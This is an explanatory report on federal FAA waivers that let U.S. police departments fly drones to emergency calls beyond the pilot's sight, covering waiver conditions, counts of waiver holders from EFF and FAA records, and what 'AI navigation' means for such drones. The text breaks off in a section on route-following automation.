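# Federal waivers for AI-navigated police drones in the United States

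## What was reported in August 2026 and how police drone response works

Drone as first responder (DFR) is the practice of sending a camera drone to an emergency call, often ahead of officers or firefighters. The drone typically waits on a rooftop, and the person responsible for the flight often sits at a desk too far away to see it. A U.S. police department that wants to fly this way needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation.

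Ludwig (2026) wrote in *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* that hundreds of local police departments had received federal waivers to fly "surveillance drones that navigate with AI". The news site Truthout published the article on 10 August 2026, and The Appeal, a site that covers criminal justice, co-published it.

Ludwig drew on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had obtained from the FAA under the Freedom of Information Act. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026), posted on EFF's site on 23 July, had already described the records, which list more than 1,000 public safety agencies that had received waivers by February 2026. The blog Techdirt reprinted the post on 11 August. Ludwig also interviewed Beryl Lipton, a senior investigative researcher at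 EFF, about what the drones can do. The versions that circulated that month therefore rely on the same list and largely the same interpretation of it.

### Three claims in one sentence

Ludwig's sentence contains three claims that readers can check separately: that hundreds of police departments are involved, that they hold federal waivers, and that their drones navigate with AI.

The number of police departments is the easiest claim to check. EFF's total of 1,000 includes fire and emergency management agencies, so it is not a count of police forces. But Ludwig wrote that the vast majority of the names belong to law enforcement, so "hundreds" is a conservative description. Readers can look up a particular town in the FAA's public table, which lists each holder's name and city and the waiver's start and expiration dates.

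The claim that the departments hold waivers is also well supported, though a waiver is only permission. EFF acknowledged that not every department with a waiver had launched a programme, and treated applying for one as a sign of strong interest. A waiver is also not federal approval of surveillance or of AI. In its answers to applicants, *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025), the FAA called DFR "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations". The agency mainly waives a pilot's duty to look out for other aircraft, which nobody can perform in the usual way from the ground.

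The claim about AI is harder to pin down. Lipton told Ludwig that "the human increasingly is not flying the drone" and that these drones "don't have a pilot", though someone is often there to manage the video. This is mistaken as a statement of the rules. Under the FAA's ordinary regulations for small drones, eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* makes one designated person directly responsible for the flight, and the FAA built the police waiver around one such pilot for each drone. Lipton is closer to right if she means that nobody has their hands on the controls for much of the trip. But "AI" could then mean anything from following a stored route to steering around a tree to keeping a moving car in the picture, which require very different amounts of machine judgement. Local reporters use the word just as loosely. Firehouse's *Meridian, ID, to Roll Out Drone as a First Responder Program*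 (2026) reports that the city's police are deploying "automated, AI-assisted drones", which could mean any of these.

### Who has to see the drone

Most small drones in the United States fly under Part 107, the FAA's rules for aircraft weighing less than 55 pounds. One of those rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 107.31 Visual line of sight aircraft operation* (2022), requires the remote pilot to be able to see the drone with no aid other than glasses or contact lenses, so watching it on a video screen does not count. The remote pilot is legally responsible for the flight, even if someone else is moving the controls. A visual observer watches the drone and the sky around it and warns the pilot of trouble. When none of these people can see the drone, the flight is beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), which Part 107 forbids without a waiver.

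For a police department, the main difference is how much area a drone can cover from one launch site. *Drone as First Responder*, a police guide from CJTTEC, a testing centre linked to the US Department of Justice, gives a range of 1 to 1.5 miles when someone has to keep the drone in view, and 3 miles or more when nobody does. Increasing the range from 1.5 to 3 miles quadruples the area, from about 7 square miles to about 28.

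Remote pilots qualify by passing a written exam. As CJTTEC points out, the exam involves no flight training, so departments add their own. Miami Beach, Florida, requires 80 hours.

### One emergency call, step by step

A police drone flight usually begins with someone listening to a 911 call. Details of the call reach the drone desk through the dispatch computer, and some departments also use Live911, software that plays the call to police while the caller is still talking. UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*, a reprint of a 2026 San Diego Union-Tribune report, describes the process in Chula Vista, California. Sergeant Evan Linney hears a call, a marker appears on a map at the caller's location, and a drone climbs from the headquarters roof to 200 or 300 feet. The software locates the caller, but officers decide whether to send a drone after weighing the weather, the kind of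 call, the distance, and whether another call needs the drone more.

Some suppliers sell software that automates part of that choice. Flock Safety, best known for its licence plate cameras, owns Aerodome, whose software can determine whether a call merits a drone and then launch the nearest one. CJTTEC regards dispatch without human involvement as the next stage of DFR, but in most programmes a person still makes the decision.

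The pilot has little to do at launch if the drone is kept in a dock, a box where it lands and recharges unattended. With software from BRINC, an American maker of drones for police and fire agencies, staff type in an address or drop a pin on a map and the drone sets off. David Cameron, who created the police drone programme in Campbell, California, said in the FAA's *Drone Debrief* that the box opens and the drone takes "a pre-programmed route to our call". In Sterling Heights, Michigan, the launch takes as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026).

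Miami Beach police are testing a system in which an officer on the street triggers the drone's launch. During a traffic stop, the officer's Axon body camera broadcasts its position, and software from Skydio, an American maker of drones and docks, sends a drone there. The department still flies most of its missions manually because the city is compact and the pilots work closely with officers on the ground.

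On an automated flight, software steers the drone to the address while the pilot watches and can take over. Government Technology's *Dallas Drone as First Responder Program Takes to the Skies* describes a May 2026 demonstration in which a drone lifted off on its own from a fire station roof and flew nearly a mile and a half to police headquarters. Dallas drones fly at up to 35 miles an hour and each dock serves calls within 2 miles, so the longest trip should take about three and a half minutes. Tucson expects its drones to arrive in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026). Dallas police say the camera does not record on the way. Chula Vista tells its pilots not to point the camera downward until the drone is over the scene.

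People do most of the work once the drone arrives. *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026) describes an operator at a desk in San Francisco guiding a drone after a stolen white minivan, calling out its lane over the radio and reporting that only a driver was visible. When the van parked, undercover officers in an unmarked car moved in. The software's role at this stage is to relay the video to whoever needs it. In Chula Vista, any officer in the field can watch it live on a phone. Miami Beach splits the human work between a civilian, who flies the drone and studies the video, and a sworn officer, who handles the radio.

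EFF wrote that automation lets one operator "fly" several drones at once. This is still an exception under the FAA's standard waiver, and the agency considers it case by case, but suppliers are keen on it. In Lawrence's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, explains how departments might expand without adding an operator for every drone. This is appealing because staff are a large part of a programme's cost.

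When the officers no longer need the drone, or its battery runs low, the pilot recalls it or the software brings it back automatically. Staff check it for damage, sometimes only through the dock's cameras. Recharging can be slow. Police in Redmond, Washington, found that they could not quickly swap the batteries of their docked drones, which delayed their response to later calls.

Departments handle the video differently. The Chula Vista Police Department's *Drone as First Responder (DFR) Program*, a 2023 fact sheet, says the department will delete video within a year unless it becomes evidence in a case. The department stores the video on Evidence.com, a commercial cloud service that also holds its body camera footage. Dallas police say they record only for felonies, under a warrant, with consent or in "extreme emergencies". The flight software logs the drone's path, staff enter the details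 of the incident, and many departments show some of this information on a public map.

### From one rooftop to the fast process of 2025

In May 2018 the FAA chose Chula Vista's police and nine other teams for a national trial of drones in ordinary airspace. On 22 October that year the department began flying drones to calls within about a mile of its headquarters. It told the local broadcaster KPBS that a drone could arrive in less than two minutes, while officers normally took up to six.

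Each flight needed two licensed people. One stood on the roof, prepared the drone and watched the sky. The other, a police officer known as the teleoperator, sat indoors and flew the drone to the scene by video. According to AOPA's 2019 account, *These police drones are first on the scene*, the pilot on the roof could take back full control by moving the control stick slightly if another aircraft came near.

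Other departments admired this arrangement more than they copied it. Jay Stanley, who wrote a report on police drones for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), said in Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024) that officers joke that a trip to the Chula Vista department is like "visiting Mecca". But the arrangement was expensive to run. When Police Magazine described it, the department had four launch roofs with a civilian pilot on each, in addition to the officer flying from the office.

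DRONERESPONDERS, a trade group for public safety agencies that use drones, pressed the FAA and the White House to end the need for rooftop observers. Its director, Charles Werner, a retired fire chief, called the rooftop observer "cost and weather prohibitive" in McNabb's *Major Breakthrough in Drone as First Responder (DFR) Waivers* (2025). Werner named one other big obstacle, the time and complexity of winning approval for the technology that would replace the observer.

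Werner also kept a running log of the FAA's next steps in Police1's *Navigating the latest FAA drone regulation updates for public safety*. In October 2024 the agency gave Campbell an experimental waiver to run DFR flights without an observer, using radar, optical sensors and a receiver for the position signals that many aircraft broadcast. In December the police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, received the first DFR waiver under Part 107 that did not require an observer. At the start of April 2025, the FAA introduced a new process for public safety agencies. Applications now went to one FAA office for review instead of two, and a department could apply by email with a questionnaire and a paragraph or two about its plans. Werner expected the wait to fall from ten months to several weeks. CJTTEC later reported that the FAA was approving most applications within a week.

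Ludwig wrote that surveillance companies often offer police free trials and help with waiver applications. CJTTEC describes an unnamed department that pays about $220,000 a year for two BRINC drones in a package that included the FAA filing. Dallas got its drones through a $120.6 million amendment to its contract with Axon, which also covers body cameras, stun weapons and cloud storage. A waiver can therefore result from a purchase or a sales campaign as easily as from a department's own long deliberation. This weakens EFF's inference that departments that apply are strongly interested, at least for those that had a vendor fill in the forms.

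In March 2025 Werner, who had lobbied for the change and had an interest in promoting it, counted about 40 DFR programmes in the country and predicted more than a thousand within two years. By February 2026, EFF's list of agencies with waivers had passed a thousand. That doesn't confirm the forecast, which was about programmes, because a department can hold a waiver for its full four years without ever buying a dock.

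## What the federal waiver permits and what it leaves in force

Part 91 of the federal aviation rules, the general code for flying in the United States, requires pilots to watch for other aircraft and keep clear of them, a duty known as "see and avoid" (rule 91.113(b)). The FAA interprets this as a duty to look out from inside the aircraft. Because nobody is inside a drone, the agency considers the rule impossible to follow even when the pilot has a clear view of the drone from the ground. A police department that flies under Part 91 therefore needs a waiver for any drone flight, and the same waiver covers flights within and beyond the pilot's sight.

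Departments could seek a waiver under Part 107 instead, but Part 91 lets a government agency certify its own pilots and aircraft. Part 107 requires remote pilots to pass a written exam, which a department that flies only under Part 91 can skip. Jakee Stoltz, who directs regulatory affairs at Skydio, recommended the exam anyway in Skydio's *FAA Part 91 BVLOS Waiver Deep Dive* (2025). Stoltz's webinars explain each condition of the waiver, though Skydio has an interest in the waiver's popularity because it sells both application help and drones that meet the conditions.

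The waiver covers more than see and avoid. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025) for the Chula Vista police waives all or part of eight rules. One sets minimum safe altitudes, which would otherwise keep a drone far above the rooftops. Several others require pilots to talk to air traffic control near airports. The certificate also replaces the standard weather limits with its own. Visibility must be at least 3 miles at the pilot's control station, even though the drone may be miles away. The drone must stay 500 feet below any cloud and 2,000 feet to the side of it.

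### What replaces the lookout

The waiver has two versions. According to the FAA's July 2025 figures, about 87% of applicants fit the version for shielded operation, in which the drone stays low or close to buildings, trees and other obstacles. Crewed aircraft rarely fly there because they would risk hitting the obstacles. The drone must also carry a flashing anti-collision light, and the pilot must have "ADS-B In", a receiver for other aircraft's position signals.

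The other 13% have detect and avoid equipment, which uses radar, sound or cameras to find aircraft, including those that broadcast nothing. They can fly at up to 400 feet wherever their sensors reach. Pearland, Texas, was the first test case for replacing human observers with such equipment, Police1 reported. The equipment must meet industry standards and federal radio rules. The FAA's *Public Safety Toolkit* steers departments without it towards the shielded version. A department with the 400-foot waiver can also make shielded flights outside its sensors' range.

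The shielded waiver sets no maximum distance from the pilot, so a drone's range depends on its battery, the radio link and the surrounding airspace. Flights at 400 feet have to stay within the area the sensors cover, so a department that wants to fly higher has to buy more sensor coverage.

The FAA requires the ADS-B receiver to pick up both frequencies on which aircraft broadcast, 978 and 1090 megahertz. The receiver must be on the drone or under the department's control, unless an FAA-approved supplier provides the data. Stoltz told departments that flight-tracking services such as FlightAware and Flightradar24 do not qualify. These services depend partly on crowdsourced receivers, can miss aircraft at low altitude, and may show positions that are moments old. The waiver contains no instructions for using the signal. Stoltz advised departments to check that the alerts give a pilot who is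 busy with the video enough time to react.

A more basic weakness of ADS-B In is that it cannot detect aircraft that are not broadcasting. Stoltz writes in Skydio's *What’s New in Part 91 BVLOS for Public Safety in 2026* (2026) that the New York police received a citywide approval in late 2024 without observers or elaborate detection equipment, and that Las Vegas followed. These first approvals made some allowance for the weakness, since both cities lie in the airspace around the country's busiest airports, where a high share of aircraft broadcast their position. The FAA then gave Oklahoma City a similar approval without that airspace requirement, and this became the model for everyone else. Where fewer aircraft broadcast, the safety case depends more on the drone's low altitude.

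Helicopters are a difficulty because they fly low when they land at hospitals. While helping the police in Elgin, Illinois, with a trial, Stoltz found that the FAA's drone map showed no restrictions in the city, although there were two hospital helipads in or near the flying area. The FAA sets no fixed distance that drones must keep from a helipad. Elgin's police chose to program a small no-fly zone around each one.

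### How high a shielded drone can fly

In uncontrolled airspace, where air traffic controllers do not direct flights, a shielded drone can fly up to 200 feet above the ground. It can go higher only if an obstruction stands within 100 feet of it. Even then it must stay within 100 feet of the obstruction's top and no more than 400 feet above the ground. Beside an obstruction H feet tall, the ceiling in feet is:

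ceiling = the smaller of 400 and (the larger of 200 and H + 100)

The drone may ordinarily fly no higher than 200 feet. Within 100 feet of a tower or building, it may fly up to 100 feet above the top of the structure, but never above 400 feet. The limit is therefore 350 feet near a 250-foot tower and 400 feet near a 350-foot building. Near a 40-foot house, the limit stays at 200 feet, because 100 feet above the roof would be only 140 feet. Police can therefore send a drone to check an alarm on the roof of a 25-storey building, to take Stoltz's example, but they cannot fly it across town at that height.

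Some early waivers are stricter. Chula Vista's, which the FAA signed on 10 June 2025, uses 50 feet instead of 100, so the ceiling beside the 250-foot tower is 300 feet. By 3 July the agency was giving applicants the 100-foot figure. Chula Vista's drones reportedly climb to 200 or 300 feet at launch. The higher launches presumably rely on another approval, since this certificate would not allow them over open ground.

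The FAA publishes maps that divide the airspace near airports into squares and give each a maximum height for drones. A shielded drone must stay below that height or 200 feet, whichever is lower. It cannot fly in a square marked zero without a second authorization, which takes longer to get because the airport usually takes part in the decision. When Salt Lake City's police applied for one, airport staff asked them to stay east of a particular road and below 150 feet.

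Chula Vista has a second authorization. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* (2026) lets the city's police fly at up to 200 feet in marked areas near a naval landing field and a civilian airport without calling either tower. It lasts two years, half as long as the main waiver. The department must publish a notice to other pilots, which ordinary flights under the main waiver don't require. The notice is normally due at least 24 hours ahead, but first responders can give shorter notice, or none if publishing it might endanger people on the ground.

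### Who qualifies and how they apply

An applicant must legally qualify as both an operator of public aircraft and a public safety organization. A city's drone counts as a public aircraft if the city owns it, or has leased it exclusively for at least 90 days in a row, and does not fly it commercially. Read literally, this excludes a drone that a manufacturer lends for a few weeks' trial. A public safety organization is one whose main work is the safety and well-being of the public.

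A city police department passes both tests easily. Volunteer fire companies and non-profit search teams usually fail the public aircraft test. The FAA (2025) has combined several Part 107 waivers into one that they can use in emergencies, but Stoltz said that it requires the pilot to stay on site and within a mile of the drone. The public safety test matters less than it did. Skydio's *Obtain a Public Safety Part 91 BVLOS Waiver*, a guide updated in September 2026, describes a similar fast waiver for government bodies that are not public safety organizations. A city's public works department could presumably apply.

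A department applies by emailing a signed form, a letter declaring that it meets the two tests, a description of the planned flights, and a checklist of conditions, which had 20 items in January 2026. An official whom the FAA calls the "responsible person" initials every condition and answers to the agency for training and records. This person does not have to be a pilot. Departments that want to fly at 400 feet also describe their detection equipment. A department does not have to name a drone model and can apply before choosing one.

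New York's approval took more than a year. By April 2025 the average wait had fallen to about 30 days. In the first two months of the new process, approval for the shielded version took six days on average. Stoltz counted three approvals at the end of 2024 and about 900 a year later.

The agency can work this fast because it has already done most of the safety analysis. It identified a standard set of hazards, chose precautions for each, and now asks departments to agree to them. According to Stoltz, a missing initial or signature often delays an application. Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* (March 2026) reports that John Meehan of the FAA described similar problems to a conference of public safety drone operators, with departments filling in the checklists wrongly or forgetting to attach documents.

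So a six-day approval means that the FAA has not looked closely at how well a particular department flies, though not that it ignored the risk of collision. The Chula Vista certificate states that the department has "established adequate mitigations", but under this process the FAA wrote most of those precautions itself. Meehan's team has also seen departments argue that they need the waiver for safety while proposing to move risk from officers to bystanders.

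The waiver lasts 48 months. Chula Vista's runs from 9 June 2025 to 30 June 2029. The FAA can cancel it at any time, for example if the department breaks one of the waiver's 37 special conditions.

### What came before

The 2025 waiver combined several older approvals in one document. Two of them allowed flight beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's *First Responder Tactical Beyond Visual Line of Sight (TBVLOS) 91.113 Waiver Guide* describes one for short flights during extreme emergencies, such as a search behind a burning building. The FAA's *First Responder Beyond Visual Line of Sight (FR-BVLOS) 91.113 Waiver Guide* describes another for longer flights with people watching the sky. To get either one, a department had to hold a Part 91 authorization and then apply in two stages.

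| | Tactical approval | First responder approval | Shielded waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| When police could use it | Extreme emergencies, to protect life | Missions in which the drone was critical to success | No test of urgency |
| Distance | Within 1,500 feet of the pilot | As far as the pilot or observers could see 2 miles around the drone | No set limit |
| Height in uncontrolled airspace | 50 feet above the nearest obstacle, up to 400 feet | 400 feet | 200 feet, or up to 400 feet beside an obstruction |

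The shielded waiver sets a somewhat lower altitude limit than the first responder approval but gives departments much more freedom over when and where to fly. It drops the earlier requirement that drones avoid highly congested areas on the way to a call, which made the first responder approval a poor fit for city centres.

The older limits existed for air safety, but they also kept drones away from minor incidents. A department could hardly have used the tactical approval for a noise complaint, but under the shielded waiver it can send a drone to one if it follows the rules on height, equipment and flight over people.

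Departments can keep using their older approvals until they expire, but the FAA will not renew them. It has also stopped approving Chula Vista's original arrangement of a rooftop observer and an indoor pilot. The new waiver still allows observers, but the FAA no longer accepts them as a substitute for flying low or installing detection equipment.

### The rules that remain

Pilots flying under the waiver must still follow Rule 91.111(a), which forbids flying so close to another aircraft as to create a collision hazard. The FAA chose to keep this rule in force, although it is on the agency's list of rules that it can waive. Chula Vista's pilots must also give way to all crewed aircraft and stay out of the traffic at airports and heliports.

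The drone's anti-collision light must flash day and night. Pilots can dim it for safety reasons, but the FAA forbids "lights out" flight because an unlit drone is too dangerous to other aircraft, so police cannot use this waiver to follow someone with an unlit drone. The drone must also broadcast its identity and position by radio, using Remote ID, unless the FAA agrees otherwise in writing. Both requirements are for safety and accountability in the air, but they also make a drone somewhat easier to notice from the ground.

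The limits on flying over people depend on the purpose of the flight. If the aim is to protect someone's life, the drone can pass over others without special equipment, though no lower or longer than necessary. On any other flight over people, the department needs one of the following:

- a drone that meets the FAA's Part 107 standards for flight over people
- guards or a brake on the propellers, if the drone weighs no more than 0.88 pounds
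- a parachute as well as propeller protection, if it is heavier

A single person on a pavement triggers these requirements, and police officers count unless they are part of the flight crew. Stoltz pointed out that a docked drone flying two miles across a town will almost inevitably pass over somebody, and recommended parachutes for such flights. Skydio sells the parachutes, but the FAA gives similar advice. It reminds departments that "not every call out is a life safety emergency" and suggests suitable equipment for departments that plan to send a drone to every call. The department first judges which calls qualify, and the FAA would rarely hear about a generous judgement.

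The FAA requires no routine reports. A department must keep lists of its pilots and drones, evidence of training, and a record of flight times with monthly totals, and show them if the FAA asks. It has to email the FAA if a drone comes within 500 feet of a crewed aircraft or goes out of control, and it must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. The certificate does not require a department to record why it sent a drone, whom the camera filmed or how long it kept the video. Anyone who wants this information has to look at the department's own records.

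### Where AI and cameras come in

The FAA writes that DFR usually means a "semi-autonomous" flight over "some (undefined) distance at some (undefined) altitude in order to do something (undefined)". The agency evaluates whether the drone will endanger other aircraft or people below.

Software can do much of the flying under this waiver, but it does not have to. An officer steering a drone by hand from a desk for the entire trip would need the same permission. A department could fly a drone that avoids trees by itself under Part 107 without a waiver, as long as the pilot kept it in sight. The only automatic manoeuvre that Chula Vista's certificate requires is a pre-programmed return home if the radio link fails. However, the usual limit of one drone per pilot indirectly restricts automation.

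Ludwig's phrase "navigate with AI" therefore fairly describes the drones some departments may fly, but not what the FAA waived.

Chula Vista's certificate sets no conditions on filming. The word "camera" appears once, in a list of attachments that count towards the drone's 55-pound weight limit. If the drone was flying legally, a department could film a back garden for half an hour without breaking any of the certificate's conditions, though it might break a state law or a local ordinance. The FAA notes on the certificate that it waives neither, and includes the same note in *Certificate of Waiver Number 91.113-2026-00571* (2026), for the police in Toledo, Ohio.

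## How many departments hold waivers: the federal records

Published totals for DFR waivers and programmes range from about 15 to 1,600. Some are totals of agencies, others are of waivers or working programmes, and they cover different years. The two most useful records are the list EFF obtained and the table the FAA publishes.

### EFF's list and the FAA's running totals

EFF lists more than 1,000 agencies that received Part 91 waivers from the FAA between April 2025, when the fast process began, and February 2026. An FAA representative told EFF that it had granted 976 DFR waivers in the seven years before April 2025. The pace therefore rose from about 12 waivers a month to about 100.

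DroneXL, a drone news site, reports that the list gives approval and expiration dates and that the FAA cleared several of the first applications within two or three days. The holders range from the Indianapolis police to the police in Seward, Alaska, and include the Naval Criminal Investigative Service.

The FAA's running totals mostly agree with this. According to EFF (2025), a spokesperson reported 410 approvals in the first two months, out of about 1,400 DFR waivers ever granted. These figures probably come from the same tally, since 976 and 410 add up to 1,386, which is close to 1,400. The FAA later reported more than 950 approvals in eight months under Parts 91 and 107 combined.

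Charles Werner, director of the trade group DRONERESPONDERS, reported in Police1's *2025* that the FAA had received 300 applications and approved 214 by 11 June 2025, eight weeks after the first applications arrived. That is about half the 410 approvals the spokesperson reported for two months. The FAA may have counted its two months from May, when EFF says the agency finalized the new requirements. A later history in Police1 gives more than 1,000 approvals within six months, which is faster than the FAA's own figure and probably wrong.

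Werner's June figures also show that the FAA rarely turned down applications. Another 78 were pending, 58 of them because the department had to fix something. That leaves at most eight refusals or withdrawals out of 300, so the number of waivers is close to the number of completed applications.

### Why the FAA's table keeps growing

The FAA's table has one row for each waiver. It had 952 rows on 21 August 2026, 1,071 on 10 September, 1,200 on 1 October and 1,600 on 30 November, the latest total found. Some of the new rows are for older waivers, so the increase of 648 is not a count of the waivers the FAA approved in that period.

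A waiver for the Coast Guard's southwest border forces was in row 325 of the FAA table on 1 October and in row 574 by 30 November. The table runs roughly from newest to oldest, so about 250 of the 400 rows added in those two months were for newer waivers. The other 150 or so appeared further down, among older waivers, because the FAA had either posted them late or listed some of them twice.

The waiver numbers, which restart each year, support this. In August the FAA table ended near the first numbers of 2026, so it left out nearly all the waivers from 2025. By the end of November the numbers for 2026 had passed 1,400. In the FAA table of that date, the numbers had already fallen to between 261 and 371 by row 1,050, and another 550 rows followed. Only about 340 lower numbers remained for 2026, so about 200 of those 550 rows must be repeats or waivers from 2025.

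Late posting probably also explains an earlier jump. One count of the table on 1 August found 535 waivers, and 20 days later the table held 417 more. The FAA would have had to approve 21 waivers a day to produce that increase, but its average for 2026 appears to be about four.

EFF's list and the FAA's table overlap, so their sum of 2,600 is too high. Both include waivers from January and February 2026, and the table now seems to include some from 2025. A better estimate combines the FAA's figure of about 950 for 2025 with the roughly 1,400 waiver numbers for 2026, which suggests that the agency had issued somewhat more than 2,000 waivers under the fast process by the end of November 2026.

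That is still not a count of agencies, because some have more than one waiver. Boston's fire department is on EFF's list and also has a waiver from late 2026 in the FAA table. Fort Worth's police have two from 2026, one numbered near the start of the FAA's series and the other more than a thousand places later. Skydio describes one Fort Worth waiver as an update of an older 400-foot approval, with clearer permission for shielded flights. The police in Hamtramck, Michigan, and Conroe, Texas, also appear twice.

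A single waiver can also cover more than one department. One in Tucson covers the police and fire departments, and one in White Plains, New York, covers police, fire and emergency management. The table omits departments that fly under Part 107. These include volunteer agencies, which recently became eligible for DFR waivers under those rules, according to Police1's *FAA expands drone oversight and operational access for public safety agencies*.

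### Who holds the waivers

In the 1 August count, police departments held 360 of the 535 waivers and sheriffs held 85. Seven pages of the FAA's table, saved between August and November, provide a rough check. They list 175 different waivers, all with 2026 numbers, and show a similar mix of holders. The table below counts joint police and fire waivers as police.

| Holder | Waivers among the 175 | Share | Share on 1 August |
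|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 111 | 63% | 67% |
| Sheriffs | 27 | 15% | 16% |
| Fire departments and all others | 37 | 21% | 17% |

Police and sheriffs together hold about four-fifths of the waivers, which supports The Appeal's statement that the vast majority of holders are law enforcement agencies. The remaining 37 include 16 fire departments, as well as state prison systems, prosecutors, emergency managers and a public power company in Omaha. Eleven of the 111 police forces in the sample belong to universities, transit systems, a school district or a state.

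California has 17 of the 175 waivers, Texas 16, Florida and Georgia 12 each, and Arizona and New York 10 each. These six states account for 44% of the sample, and the rest are spread across 31 other states and Puerto Rico. The sample is too small to rank states reliably, and some of the FAA's addresses would need correcting first. One entry lists Northern Arizona University's police in Arkansas, and another lists Connecticut's transportation department in New Jersey.

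### How 976 waivers can mean 50 programmes

The figure of 976 earlier waivers is hard to reconcile with press reports from the same period. According to reports in July 2023, 15 departments had permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. An NBC News story carried by WAND, a local television station, gives a similar number, naming Chula Vista and three departments around Los Angeles and mentioning "a dozen or so" others. Werner counted just over 50 DFR waivers between 2018 and 2024.

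Growth from about 15 in mid-2023 to about 50 by the end of 2024 is plausible. The figure of 976 almost certainly covers a wider group of approvals. Police1's log of FAA changes lists several older kinds of approval that the fast process replaced, including the tactical approval, whose 1,500-foot limit ruled out answering calls across a city. Renewals over seven years would also have raised the 976 total.

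EFF gives no breakdown of the 976, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, the FAA representative used "DFR waiver" for almost any public safety approval to fly drones out of sight, while Werner meant permission to run a DFR programme.

The Police1 history describes a rise from about 50 waivers to more than 1,000, but it compares DFR approvals with waivers that departments can use for many kinds of flight, including ordinary flights within the pilot's sight. EFF's comparison with 976 is fairer. The pace of approvals still rose about eightfold, but the number of departments interested in DFR may have risen by more or less than that.

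### Launched programmes and drones in the air

Nobody publishes a list of working DFR programmes. *Police across the country are embracing a new first responder* (2025), a repost of a Washington Post report, says this is partly because people disagree about what qualifies. CJTTEC focuses on drones that wait at fixed sites, while some agencies and suppliers also include drones that officers launch beside their patrol cars.

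CJTTEC wrote that the exact number of programmes was unknown and that "only several dozen" agencies had launched one. The statement was on its site in January 2026, and the figure is probably too low now. In August 2025 Divy Shrivastava, chief executive of the drone maker Paladin, told the Post that "a handful of departments per week" were adopting DFR. Five a week would add about 260 in a year. EFF's Beryl Lipton told The Appeal that most police applicants either already fly automated drones or are strongly considering a DFR programme. Her answer combines the two groups, so it can't be used as a count.

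In an early 2026 shareholder letter quoted by DroneXL, Axon estimated that a DFR flight begins about every 30 seconds in the United States. That would be 2,880 flights a day. Chula Vista has made more than 25,000 flights since late 2018, or about nine a day. Police in Brookhaven, Georgia, sent drones to over 1,700 calls in 2024, or nearly five a day. About 320 programmes as busy as Chula Vista's, or about 620 like Brookhaven's, would produce Axon's total.

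The best current estimate is several hundred active programmes, with CJTTEC's several dozen as a cautious lower limit. The estimate relies heavily on Axon, which sells drone-as-first-responder (DFR) systems and benefits from making the market look large. Many newer programmes are probably less active than these two, and if so, the same number of flights would be spread across more programmes.

Even several hundred programmes would put few drones in the air at once. At Axon's rate, an average of about 30 drones would be aloft across the country if each flight lasts 15 minutes, with more at busy times. As of March 2026, only 14 agencies had waivers that let one pilot fly several drones at the same time, according to DroneXL.

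Counts of police drone programmes of all kinds are much larger, and they vary widely. Axios' *AI drones are America's newest cops* (2025) reports that about 1,500 police and sheriff's departments had drones in late 2024, and CJTTEC estimates 1,700 agencies. Motorola Solutions, which sells DFR systems, cites a trade association's figure of about 6,000 police programmes and calls it a fourfold increase since late 2024. But DRONERESPONDERS had already counted more than 8,000 public safety programmes by 2023, mostly in police tactical teams. The fourfold increase probably comes from comparing two sources with different methods. In most of these programmes, an officer launches the drone at the scene, so none of the totals can be used as a count of DFR programmes.

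### "Hundreds of police departments"

The records support the August 2026 reports that hundreds of departments hold waivers, and "hundreds" was cautious. City, town and county police hold 100 of the 175 sampled waivers, or 57%. If EFF's February list had the same mix, it included about 570 local police departments. The same share of the FAA's 1,600 rows would be about 910 local police rows. Even if one in five of those were a repeat, more than 700 local police departments would hold a waiver, not counting sheriffs. The records cannot show how many of these departments have bought a drone, built a dock or used a drone to answer a call.

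## What "navigating with AI" means: the engineering evidence

Hand-flown and automated drones both have cameras, sensors and human operators, but Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* contrasts "AI-powered drones, equipped with cameras and sensors" with "standard human-operated drones".

The term "AI" covers four functions that work differently. Only one of them depends on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote.

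| Function | What the software uses | Does it need machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Following a route | Satellite position and a stored map | No |
| Estimating position without satellites | Cameras and motion sensors | No, though it can help to match images |
| Mapping and avoiding obstacles | Paired cameras, or sometimes lasers or radar | No, though it often improves the depth estimates |
| Recognising and following a person or vehicle | The main camera | In practice, yes |

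### The aircraft

The main example is the Skydio X10, a four-rotor drone that weighs just under 5 pounds. It is likely to become more common. In November 2026 Axon agreed to become the only distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada in a $1.2 billion deal, according to *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S.* (Roebuck, 2026).

Skydio's main rival is DJI, a Chinese company. TBPN Digest's *Skydio CEO* (2026), a summary of an interview with Adam Bry, puts DJI's historical share of the police market at 80%. Bry, who has an obvious interest, said Skydio now wins most new police business. Federal policy has helped. EFF wrote that DJI could not launch new products in the United States after the end of 2025, and CJTTEC notes that police cannot buy Chinese drones with federal funds. Florida, Arkansas, Mississippi and Tennessee have banned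 DJI drones for public safety use. Elsewhere, departments can keep flying the DJI models they own. Police in Asheville, North Carolina, have several, including one that launches from a dock on a pickup truck.

CJTTEC lists advertised flight times of 55 minutes for DJI's Matrice 350, 42 for BRINC's Responder and 40 for the X10. The X10 is the only one of the three for which it mentions autonomous flight as a reason to buy, so the performance figures below may not apply to the other two. CJTTEC describes Flock and Axon as integrators, which run other companies' drones through their own software, so a drone's ability to avoid a tree depends on the company that built it.

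### Following a route on a stored map

To send an X10 somewhere, the pilot right-clicks on a map and selects "Fly Here". In the simplest kind of automated flight, which hobby drones have used for years, the autopilot gets the drone's position from satellite signals and steers toward the next point on the route, correcting its course many times a second.

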